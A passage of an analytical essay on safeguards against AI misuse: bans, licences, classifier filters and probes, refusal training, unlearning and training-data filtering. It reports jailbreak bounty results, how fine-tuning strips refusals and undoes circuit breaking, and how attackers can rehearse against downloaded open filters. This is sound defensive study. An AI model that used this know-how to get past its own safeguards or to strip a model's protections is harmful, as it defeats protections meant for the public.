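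It is harder to tell how much a ban hinders the person banned. In October 2025 OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it caught any new capabilities. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the hackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Losing that kind of help would be an inconvenience. Anthropic's 2026 report describes much greater benefits, with individuals running campaigns against many victims, work that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. If that's right, being banned from the best hosted models now hinders attackers more, at least until they find a good substitute.

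### Where banned users go

Some users who are cut off from one model find another. OpenAI linked a propaganda operation that Anthropic had disrupted on Claude to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A group that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, although OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group did so.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest case. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of the launch only because the user came back. Other reports the user uploaded described running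 models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally. The campaign doesn't seem to have had much effect, since OpenAI found videos with no more than four views each, but that had little to do with the refusal.

All these reports contain only cases that a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. OpenAI often has to rely on what scammers wrote about their own earnings, which it cannot verify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal use of AI-generated content was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remained limited. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or more users. For private copies of open-weight models, there is no provider to write a threat report.

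### If criminals ignore the terms

Criminals largely ignore usage policies and licences, and when a model's weights are open, the licensor generally can't see the violation. Software can scan code to find out which model an application contains, but McDuff and colleagues note that such scans are less useful for showing whether someone uses the model in a forbidden way. They describe the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking".

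Stolen access creates a related problem for hosted providers. Anthropic's 2026 report describes attackers who stole a company's AI keys and used one of them against other organisations for about three weeks. The attackers had not agreed to the provider's terms, and revoking the key also cut off the victim's access.

Defenders of usage terms can reply that the terms also bind companies that build products on a model. These companies can be identified, and they have customers and a business to lose. Anthropic's policy forbids tools designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, so a start-up that built an undressing app on Claude could suddenly lose access to the model. OpenAI requires businesses to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models.

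This reply works less well for open weights. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models into the software that uses them. In 35.5% of cases, the developer had dropped the restrictive clauses by relicensing the work on permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar shift from restrictive to permissive licences as developers built new models on older ones, and concluded that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. A user further down the chain may therefore never see the original restrictions, though neither finding means that these developers misused anything.

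Terms also give companies grounds to act before anyone has proved a crime. If the licence for the image generator behind the undressing model in the earlier example banned non-consensual sexual images, the generator's developer could complain to an app store about the breach. Under an Apache licence, the developer would have to base the complaint on the law or the store's own rules.

Usage policies and licences can also support a lawsuit, though usually alongside stronger claims. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group accused of using stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI models on its servers and selling others the means to make harmful images. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group had used. Microsoft said the group had broken its usage rules, but the suit relied on statutes such as the US computer fraud law, so it doesn't show that a usage policy would be enough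 on its own.

Published terms may help set a standard of care, meaning what a court expects of a reasonably careful company. A fraud victim could argue that a business knew about a danger because its supplier had warned of it in a usage policy. The EU AI Act's duty to pass on acceptable use policies strengthens that argument slightly. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give this argument.

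When Google moved Gemma to Apache 2.0, it gave up most of these advantages in exchange for terms that developers already understand. It probably lost little power over criminals, because it could hardly have detected violations on private computers. It lost more by giving up its ability to hold companies that build on Gemma to a set of rules.

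## Filters around a hosted model

A filter is a separate program, usually a small model, that checks the messages between a user and the main model and blocks or flags anything that looks harmful. It can act while the main model is still answering. A provider usually enforces its usage policy after somebody has noticed a violation, and by then the model may have answered hundreds of requests.

### From request to answer

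Suppose a user asks a hosted model how to purify a restricted chemical. In a typical arrangement, an input filter first scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above the provider's cut-off, the filter blocks the request. Otherwise the main model starts to answer, and an output filter scores the answer, updating the score with each new token. If that score passes the cut-off, the answer stops, even mid-sentence.

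The provider also chooses what happens after a flag. It can show an error message, pass the request to a weaker model, or let the answer through and queue the exchange for human review. A lower cut-off for flagging catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

The main model may also refuse harmful requests itself, because developers train models to do so. This training changes the model's weights, while a filter works without changing them and can still stop an answer after a user has persuaded the model to give one. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and the system with filters blocked over 95%. The test set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14%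 doesn't show how often the model refused plainly worded requests.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built these filters. The developers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that define permitted and restricted content. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. The developers then fine-tune small models on the result.

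Developers update a filter to cover a new danger by changing its rules and retraining it. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5's biology filter in 2026, spending several weeks on the rules with advice from experts, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026).

Anthropic tested different versions of the system in different ways. In the earliest test, 183 active participants tried over two months to get a prototype to give detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a central estimate of 4,720. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

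One participant did seem to have succeeded. The output filter had correctly flagged the answer, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

The test with 10,000 jailbreaks used a later, more practical version of the filters, which cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more compute.

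In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. On the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real service, because the company didn't update the filters during the week and an automatic grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that.

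A success rate of 4.4% per attempt also understates the risk, because attackers can try again. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and 50 blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Still, the hours of work an attacker needs to get past a filter are a better measure of its strength than the share of prepared attacks it blocks.

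### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output filters with one "exchange" filter that reads the answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless on its own. This improved protection but took 50% more compute. They then put a smaller filter in front, which read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one for a final decision.

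For the last step they replaced the small filter with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In training, the system averages the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe costs almost nothing. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter filter needs about 8 billion.

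The table gives the results of the attack tests. A "serious finding" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious findings | Attempts | Added compute (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
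| Small filter, then large filter | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the best supported of these results. If the older filters added 23.7% to compute, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The gain in protection is less certain. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made one serious finding in 198,000 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older system's rate of 0.019. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% rate from 2025. The older system as rebuilt for this comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the drop from that rate is about a third.

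Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme did find some for the version with a small and a large filter, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attack methods. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

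### When nearly every request is harmless

A filter can be right about almost every request it reads and wrong about almost every request it flags. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That makes 95 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so the share of flags that are right is

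95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

A false-positive rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable if the provider only blocks flagged requests, because users can rephrase the harmless ones. Human review is more of a problem because, at five minutes per flag, the queue would take one person about 21 working weeks, nearly all of it spent reading innocent conversations. Banning every flagged user would be worse still, because the provider would close the accounts of up to 10,000 innocent customers to stop the senders of 95 harmful requests.

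Waiting for repeated flags reduces false alarms, but less than it would if the filter's errors were independent. A harmless user who sends 100 requests has about a 10% chance of at least one flag. With independent errors, fewer than one such user in 6,000 would get three. But a vaccine researcher may set off the same filter every working day, while a careful attacker may set it off only once. An investigator can't tell them apart by counting flags and has to look at what each is doing.

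A second filter makes a flag much more likely to be correct. If it checks only the flagged requests, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 90 correct flags and 100 wrong ones remain. Nearly half of the flags are then correct, but the two filters together miss ten harmful requests instead of five. This works only if the filters make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate filter agreed less closely than two separate filters did, which is one reason to combine a probe with a separate filter.

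Anthropic has also tried having the model itself flag misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude adds a short assessment after each response, with the type of harm and a priority score for human reviewers. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both miss. A 1% error rate would mean about 100,000 wrong flags in 10 million conversations, so reviewers would depend heavily on the priority score. The paper reports that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's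 other methods had missed.

A filter that reads one exchange at a time can also miss misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic opened a public test of a system that looks for such patterns while conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

### What a filter costs a small provider

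A filter with 8 billion parameters needs about 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token, at two operations per active parameter. A main model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 × 10^11, so the filter adds 2% to the compute. If the main model also has 8 billion parameters, the filter doubles the compute.

The table extends the example to cheaper designs. The last column assumes that a probe checks all traffic and passes 5.5% of it to the filter, the share that Cunningham and colleagues measured in a month of Claude traffic.

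| Active parameters in the main model | 8-billion filter on all traffic | 1-billion filter on all traffic | Probe, then 8-billion filter on 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 2% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| 40 billion | 20% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 12.5% | 5.5% |

These figures are counts of operations. The cost in money may be lower, since a filter can read many tokens at once while the main model has to write them one by one. Relying on filters for models below the compute thresholds is still a problem, because filtering adds proportionally more to the cost of running a smaller model, and small models often compete on price.

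A probe removes most of that cost. A start-up that hosts an open-weight model can use one because it has full access to the activations, though it would still need thousands of labelled examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and somebody to test the result. A company that builds an app on another provider's model can't see the activations, so it has to rely on that provider or pay for a separate filter.

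OpenAI has used another low-compute design, which Cunningham and colleagues mention. A fast filter checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, and a second filter that uses more compute examines the conversations that are. On a service that mostly handles cooking questions or software bugs, the second filter would have very little to examine.

### Open filters

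Small providers can start from existing filters. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, for example, are openly released models that label requests and answers as safe or unsafe, and a provider can run them alongside its own model.

Open filters may not perform like Anthropic's. Anthropic trained its classifiers for a narrow set of weapons topics, chose the cut-offs for its own traffic and paid people to attack the result. An open filter usually covers many kinds of harm, and a provider that installs one without adjustment has done none of that work. Attackers can also download the filter and practise on it in private until something gets through, so their failed attempts never appear in the provider's logs. Training the filter further on the provider's own examples would make such practice less reliable.

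*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an independent study, argues that recognising misuse is a capability, so stronger general models should do it better. It reports that such models do relatively well with only a basic prompt. If that's right, small filters are at a disadvantage in subtler cases, and so is a small model judging its own conversations. The study also notes that outsiders can't access the leading companies' monitoring systems, which makes it hard to test private and open filters side by side.

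### Why fraud is harder to filter

The published results above mostly concern weapons, where the text itself is dangerous. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are harmful whoever reads them. A fraudulent message, however, can have the same wording as a legitimate one. A courier or a thief could send the same text saying that a parcel is waiting and asking for a small customs fee by tonight through a link. The thief's message is fraud because the sender isn't the courier, which can't be determined from the text alone.

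Romance scams are also hard to filter, because a flattering dating profile for an invented person reads much like one for a real person. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a network of fake dating apps. A filter strict enough to stop text written for scams would also block legitimate requests from shops, charities and people looking for a date.

Filters still catch careless fraudsters, who explain what they are doing or ask for a copy of a particular bank's login page. A provider learns more about other fraudsters from their pattern of use, such as one account writing as forty different women, than from any single message. Finding these patterns requires stored conversations and investigators, and a small host may have neither.

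### Anthropic's release pause

Claude Fable 5 shows how much a company may have to give up to rely on filters for a strong model. At launch in June 2026, flagged requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters blocked or redirected their test prompts. On one programming benchmark, the filters redirected every prompt. On cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its filters performed about as well as Opus 4.8, as intended.

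After researchers at Amazon got past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic added a filter that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic said that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure applies to one known technique and can't be used to predict how well the filter would block a new one.

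*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the launch, defends the false alarms. It argues that the public was never going to get the model without filters, so the alternative to being sent to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. That seems right for most customers, but not for a biologist whose questions nearly all went to Opus.

By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause and said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

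News coverage tended to merge the release pause with another decision announced the same day, to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the training delay was meant to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The release pause is the one that concerns misuse, and it depends on how well the filters work, not on training compute. It is also voluntary and binds only Anthropic.

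### Leaving the filter out

A filter, however accurate, protects only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic also lifts some filters for approved users of Mythos 5. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can run it without a filter, even if the developer published a good one with the weights. A responsible start-up may install one, but the person behind the undressing model in the earlier example won't, because a working filter would block the images its customers want.

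## Restrictions built into the model's weights

The only developer safeguards that come with a downloaded model are those trained into its weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning suppresses knowledge that the model already has, while data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Developers can also train for tamper resistance, which is how much further training a safeguard withstands before it stops working.

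### Refusal training

Pre-training alone produces a language model that will continue almost any text, including a request for malware. To change this, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or has it respond to many such requests and rewards it for declining. This makes a refusal the most likely response but doesn't erase the knowledge needed to answer.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in 2025, it measured how much ability a model can retain while refusing to use it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). On one set of long-form biology questions, the safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored above the human experts. Some of that gain came from extra training in biology, but the model must already have had much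 of the ability.

Fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply. When OpenAI tried this itself, the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell close to zero, and the model got no worse at difficult science questions. Most people who want such a model don't have to train it, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy report on open-weight models, cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests often missed the change. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products could therefore publish a less safe version without knowing it. Refusal training still stops people who use an unmodified copy and won't look for another.

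### Unlearning and the early work on tamper resistance

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The developer collects one set of texts about the dangerous subject and another about everything else, then trains the finished model to forget the dangerous subject while retaining its other knowledge.

Circuit breaking, a method from 2024, does this by changing the model's activations, the same internal numbers that a probe reads. If a is the list of activations before the training and a′ the list afterwards, the training aims for

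a′ ≈ a on ordinary text, and a′ · a ≈ 0 on dangerous text.

The second condition puts the new activations at right angles to the old ones, which should disrupt the information later layers would have used to produce an answer. A developer can add latent adversarial training, which alters the activations to bring the dangerous knowledge back while training the model to withstand these changes.

Another method from 2024, called TAR, simulates the attacker's fine-tuning during the developer's own training. In general form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

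L_ordinary(θ) − λ × L_dangerous(A(θ))

where L is the model's error on each kind of task, A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and λ sets how much the developer cares about tampering. Good weights keep the error on ordinary tasks low and the error on dangerous tasks high, even after the attack.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review these earlier techniques in *Deep Ignorance* and conclude that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of text.) They left TAR out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

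Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, probably because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, and the protection quickly stopped working. That text can't have taught the models much about dangerous viruses, so the training must have uncovered knowledge that circuit breaking had only hidden.

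These methods are hard to compare because researchers test their own defences with different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of evaluation and offers a common set of tests. It applies nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and covers harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

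O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep the knowledge out of their models from the start. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were from a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. They report that each run took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, so the results are direct evidence about models below every current compute threshold.

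The models differed in what the researchers removed from the training text. They used WMDP-Bio as a practical target. This public test covers knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, and the filter had to find similar text among hundreds of millions of web pages.

The filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which the researchers had extracted from the papers with another language model. Documents with at least two of the terms then went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell the dangerous subjects from ordinary biology. In the main phase, about 92% of documents passed the first stage without further checks.

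A stricter version removed every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. Much of that was probably harmless, since the list includes words like "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". In a test on a mixture of papers and web pages, the word list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch. A laxer classifier setting removed under 1% of the main-phase text.

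### What the filtered models had learned

Measuring a model's ignorance was difficult because some questions on the original multiple-choice test could be answered correctly without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also made a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which answer it rates as most likely.

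| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | |

When the researchers scored the answers separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering had a weaker effect on the multiple-choice results. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the filtered models kept about half of that advantage, scoring 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at guessing rather than knowledge of biology, but the table doesn't show how much.

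General ability, measured as the average of four standard tests, hardly changed. Two of the filtered models made small gains, largely from one test on predicting the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also varied a lot in other experiments, so I wouldn't read the gains as a benefit of filtering. The averages could also hide damage in fields close to the target, such as immunology, where a doctor might notice it.

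OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training it, but had not done so for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. This suggests that partial filtering may achieve very little, since half a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, but a comparison of two different models is not a controlled experiment. According to O'Brien, a separate study by Anthropic reached conclusions similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*.

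### Ten thousand steps of retraining

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the papers that the filter was meant to exclude. The longest attacks ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any comparable study that they knew of. The attacks increased the filtered models' knowledge of the papers' content, but it remained well below the unfiltered model's level before any attack. The researchers estimated that filtering was over ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods that modify a finished model. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which had defeated circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models.

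They also tried adding false information about the dangerous subjects to the training text. This failed, and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology made the models more familiar with the field and so better at guessing.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't much. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $100 at the rental price assumed earlier of $2 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They have more hope that attackers will struggle to find good training material, and point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

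That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it includes the cost of writing the test questions, and the documents were published papers. Still, the argument is right that the tamper resistance of filtering depends on how scarce the missing material is. Detailed knowledge about a weapon may be hard to find and hard for a novice to judge. By contrast, if the developer of the original image generator in the earlier example had removed every nude picture from its training data, the person who fine-tuned it into an undressing model could have found replacements in an afternoon.

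### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the user pastes it into the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on summaries of papers from the excluded set. The filtered models did poorly without the summaries but, like the unfiltered model, did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt.

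Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject, wherever the facts come from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when they were given the answer. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the summaries, none of the defences worked.

In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness was limited, since a person who could find the right paper could read it themselves. Kyle O'Brien, the study's joint first author, has since changed his mind, writing that this reasoning suited the era of chatbots (O'Brien, 2026). AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously even though he knows how to code, and a person who already has the right papers could presumably benefit in the same way. He now calls data filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that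 his paper made it look too good.

Readers of O'Brien's posts raised the concern that a model that understands chemistry in general might work out the missing facts for itself, and that a better reasoner should do so more easily. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size, so the experiments can't rule this out. O'Brien expects that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will stop working as models improve.

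A hosted model's ability to use facts supplied to it can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users. Someone who stole the weights would then get a model without the knowledge available to trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory.

### Facts, habits and general skill

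Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language and general harmfulness. Two other research groups removed such text from the training data, then gave the models ordinary safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups speculated that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation that fits both sets of results. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents and can't learn them from the rest. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, but it makes sense to decide whether to filter by checking whether the harm depends on facts found in a few identifiable places.

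Fraud fails that test. To write the fake parcel message from the previous section, a model has to have learned how couriers write to customers, how to sound urgent and what a customs fee is. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove most business correspondence from the training data, and the model would then be of little use for honest work. Persuasion is similar, since a model can learn it from advertising, sermons and love letters.

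Hacking depends partly on specialised material, such as collections of working exploits, but much of it is ordinary programming skill used for a different purpose. Zhuo and colleagues argue that filtering training data misses the main source of the risk, because a model can infer a weakness by reasoning about a system it has never seen.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tested this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the improvement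 between generations outweighed the loss from filtering.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was significantly weaker than the most recent leading models, according to a joint assessment in July by British and American government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits and offensive operations during the tests.

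By December the filtered successor had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, a leading model from June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Neither model completed the hardest range. In July AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at offensive cyber tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held.

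The unfiltered version might have done even better, so Moonshot's measures may have delayed some attackers a little. But these results provide no evidence that filtering can prevent an openly available model from becoming capable of hacking.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can find out whether it needs such restrictions by first acting as the attacker, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, giving it tools such as a web browser.

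They compared the result with OpenAI's hosted model o3 to gauge absolute danger, because the company had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, which represented the models attackers could already download, to help show the marginal risk.

The retrained gpt-oss performed below o3 overall in both fields. It beat o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities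 available to the public, and released it.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss more strictly than the other open models in the comparison, because it retrained only gpt-oss. Worst-case versions of the other models would presumably have scored higher, which would make the contribution of gpt-oss look smaller.

A developer can use this kind of test to decide on safeguards. If the most dangerous version anyone is likely to make adds almost nothing to what people can already download, restrictions in the weights won't prevent much harm. If it adds a lot, the developer can filter the training data and repeat the test, or offer the model only through its own servers. For a below-threshold model that closely resembles dozens of others, a quick comparison with those may be enough.

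Judging each release against the last can miss a gradual rise in danger, though. If every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than any already available, each can truthfully say that it added little, but after ten releases the total increase may be large. OpenAI partly guards against this by using o3 as a fixed point of comparison. A developer that compared its model only with other open models would not have this protection.

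### Training from scratch or adapting a model

For a developer that trains its own model, filtering takes little extra compute. O'Brien and colleagues put the most compute-intensive version of their pipeline at 0.83% of the operations used in training. Most of that went to preparing and training the classifier, which a developer does once. The rest depends on the amount of text, not the model's size, so it takes up a larger share of training compute for small models. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, the whole pipeline would use about 6% as many operations as training.

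Counting operations somewhat understates the cost of filtering. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours used to train one model. This share is higher than the share of operations, perhaps because many of the chips sat idle while ordinary processors searched for keywords. The table converts these figures to money at $2 per chip-hour and adds the 8-billion-parameter example from earlier sections.

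| Work | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the 6.9-billion-parameter model once | 15,600 | $31,000 |
| Filter its training text | 2,900 | $6,000 |
| Train the 8-billion-parameter example from scratch | 500,000 | $1 million |
| Fine-tune that example on ten million tokens | 0.3 | $0.70 |

The labelled examples needed to build a filter may cost more than the computing power. *Deep Ignorance* relied on papers that experts had already sorted for WMDP. A developer worried about a subject with no such collection would have to pay specialists to make one, though several developers could share it. A small developer that trains on text from a stronger model would also have to filter that text, since it could reintroduce the material removed from the rest of the training data.

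Data filtering comes too late for most small developers because they adapt somebody else's model, which has already learned whatever was in its training text. Retraining the 8-billion-parameter example on filtered data would cost a start-up about $1 million, compared with less than a dollar for the fine-tuning it had planned. The start-up can add refusal training or unlearning, but the next person to fine-tune the model can remove them.

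The best option for a company that adapts an existing model is probably to choose one whose developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and to keep such material out of its own fine-tuning set. This approach depends far more on the few companies that train popular base models than on the thousands that adapt them. It also requires those few companies to say what they removed. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they filtered or how well it worked.

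### No recall and no patch

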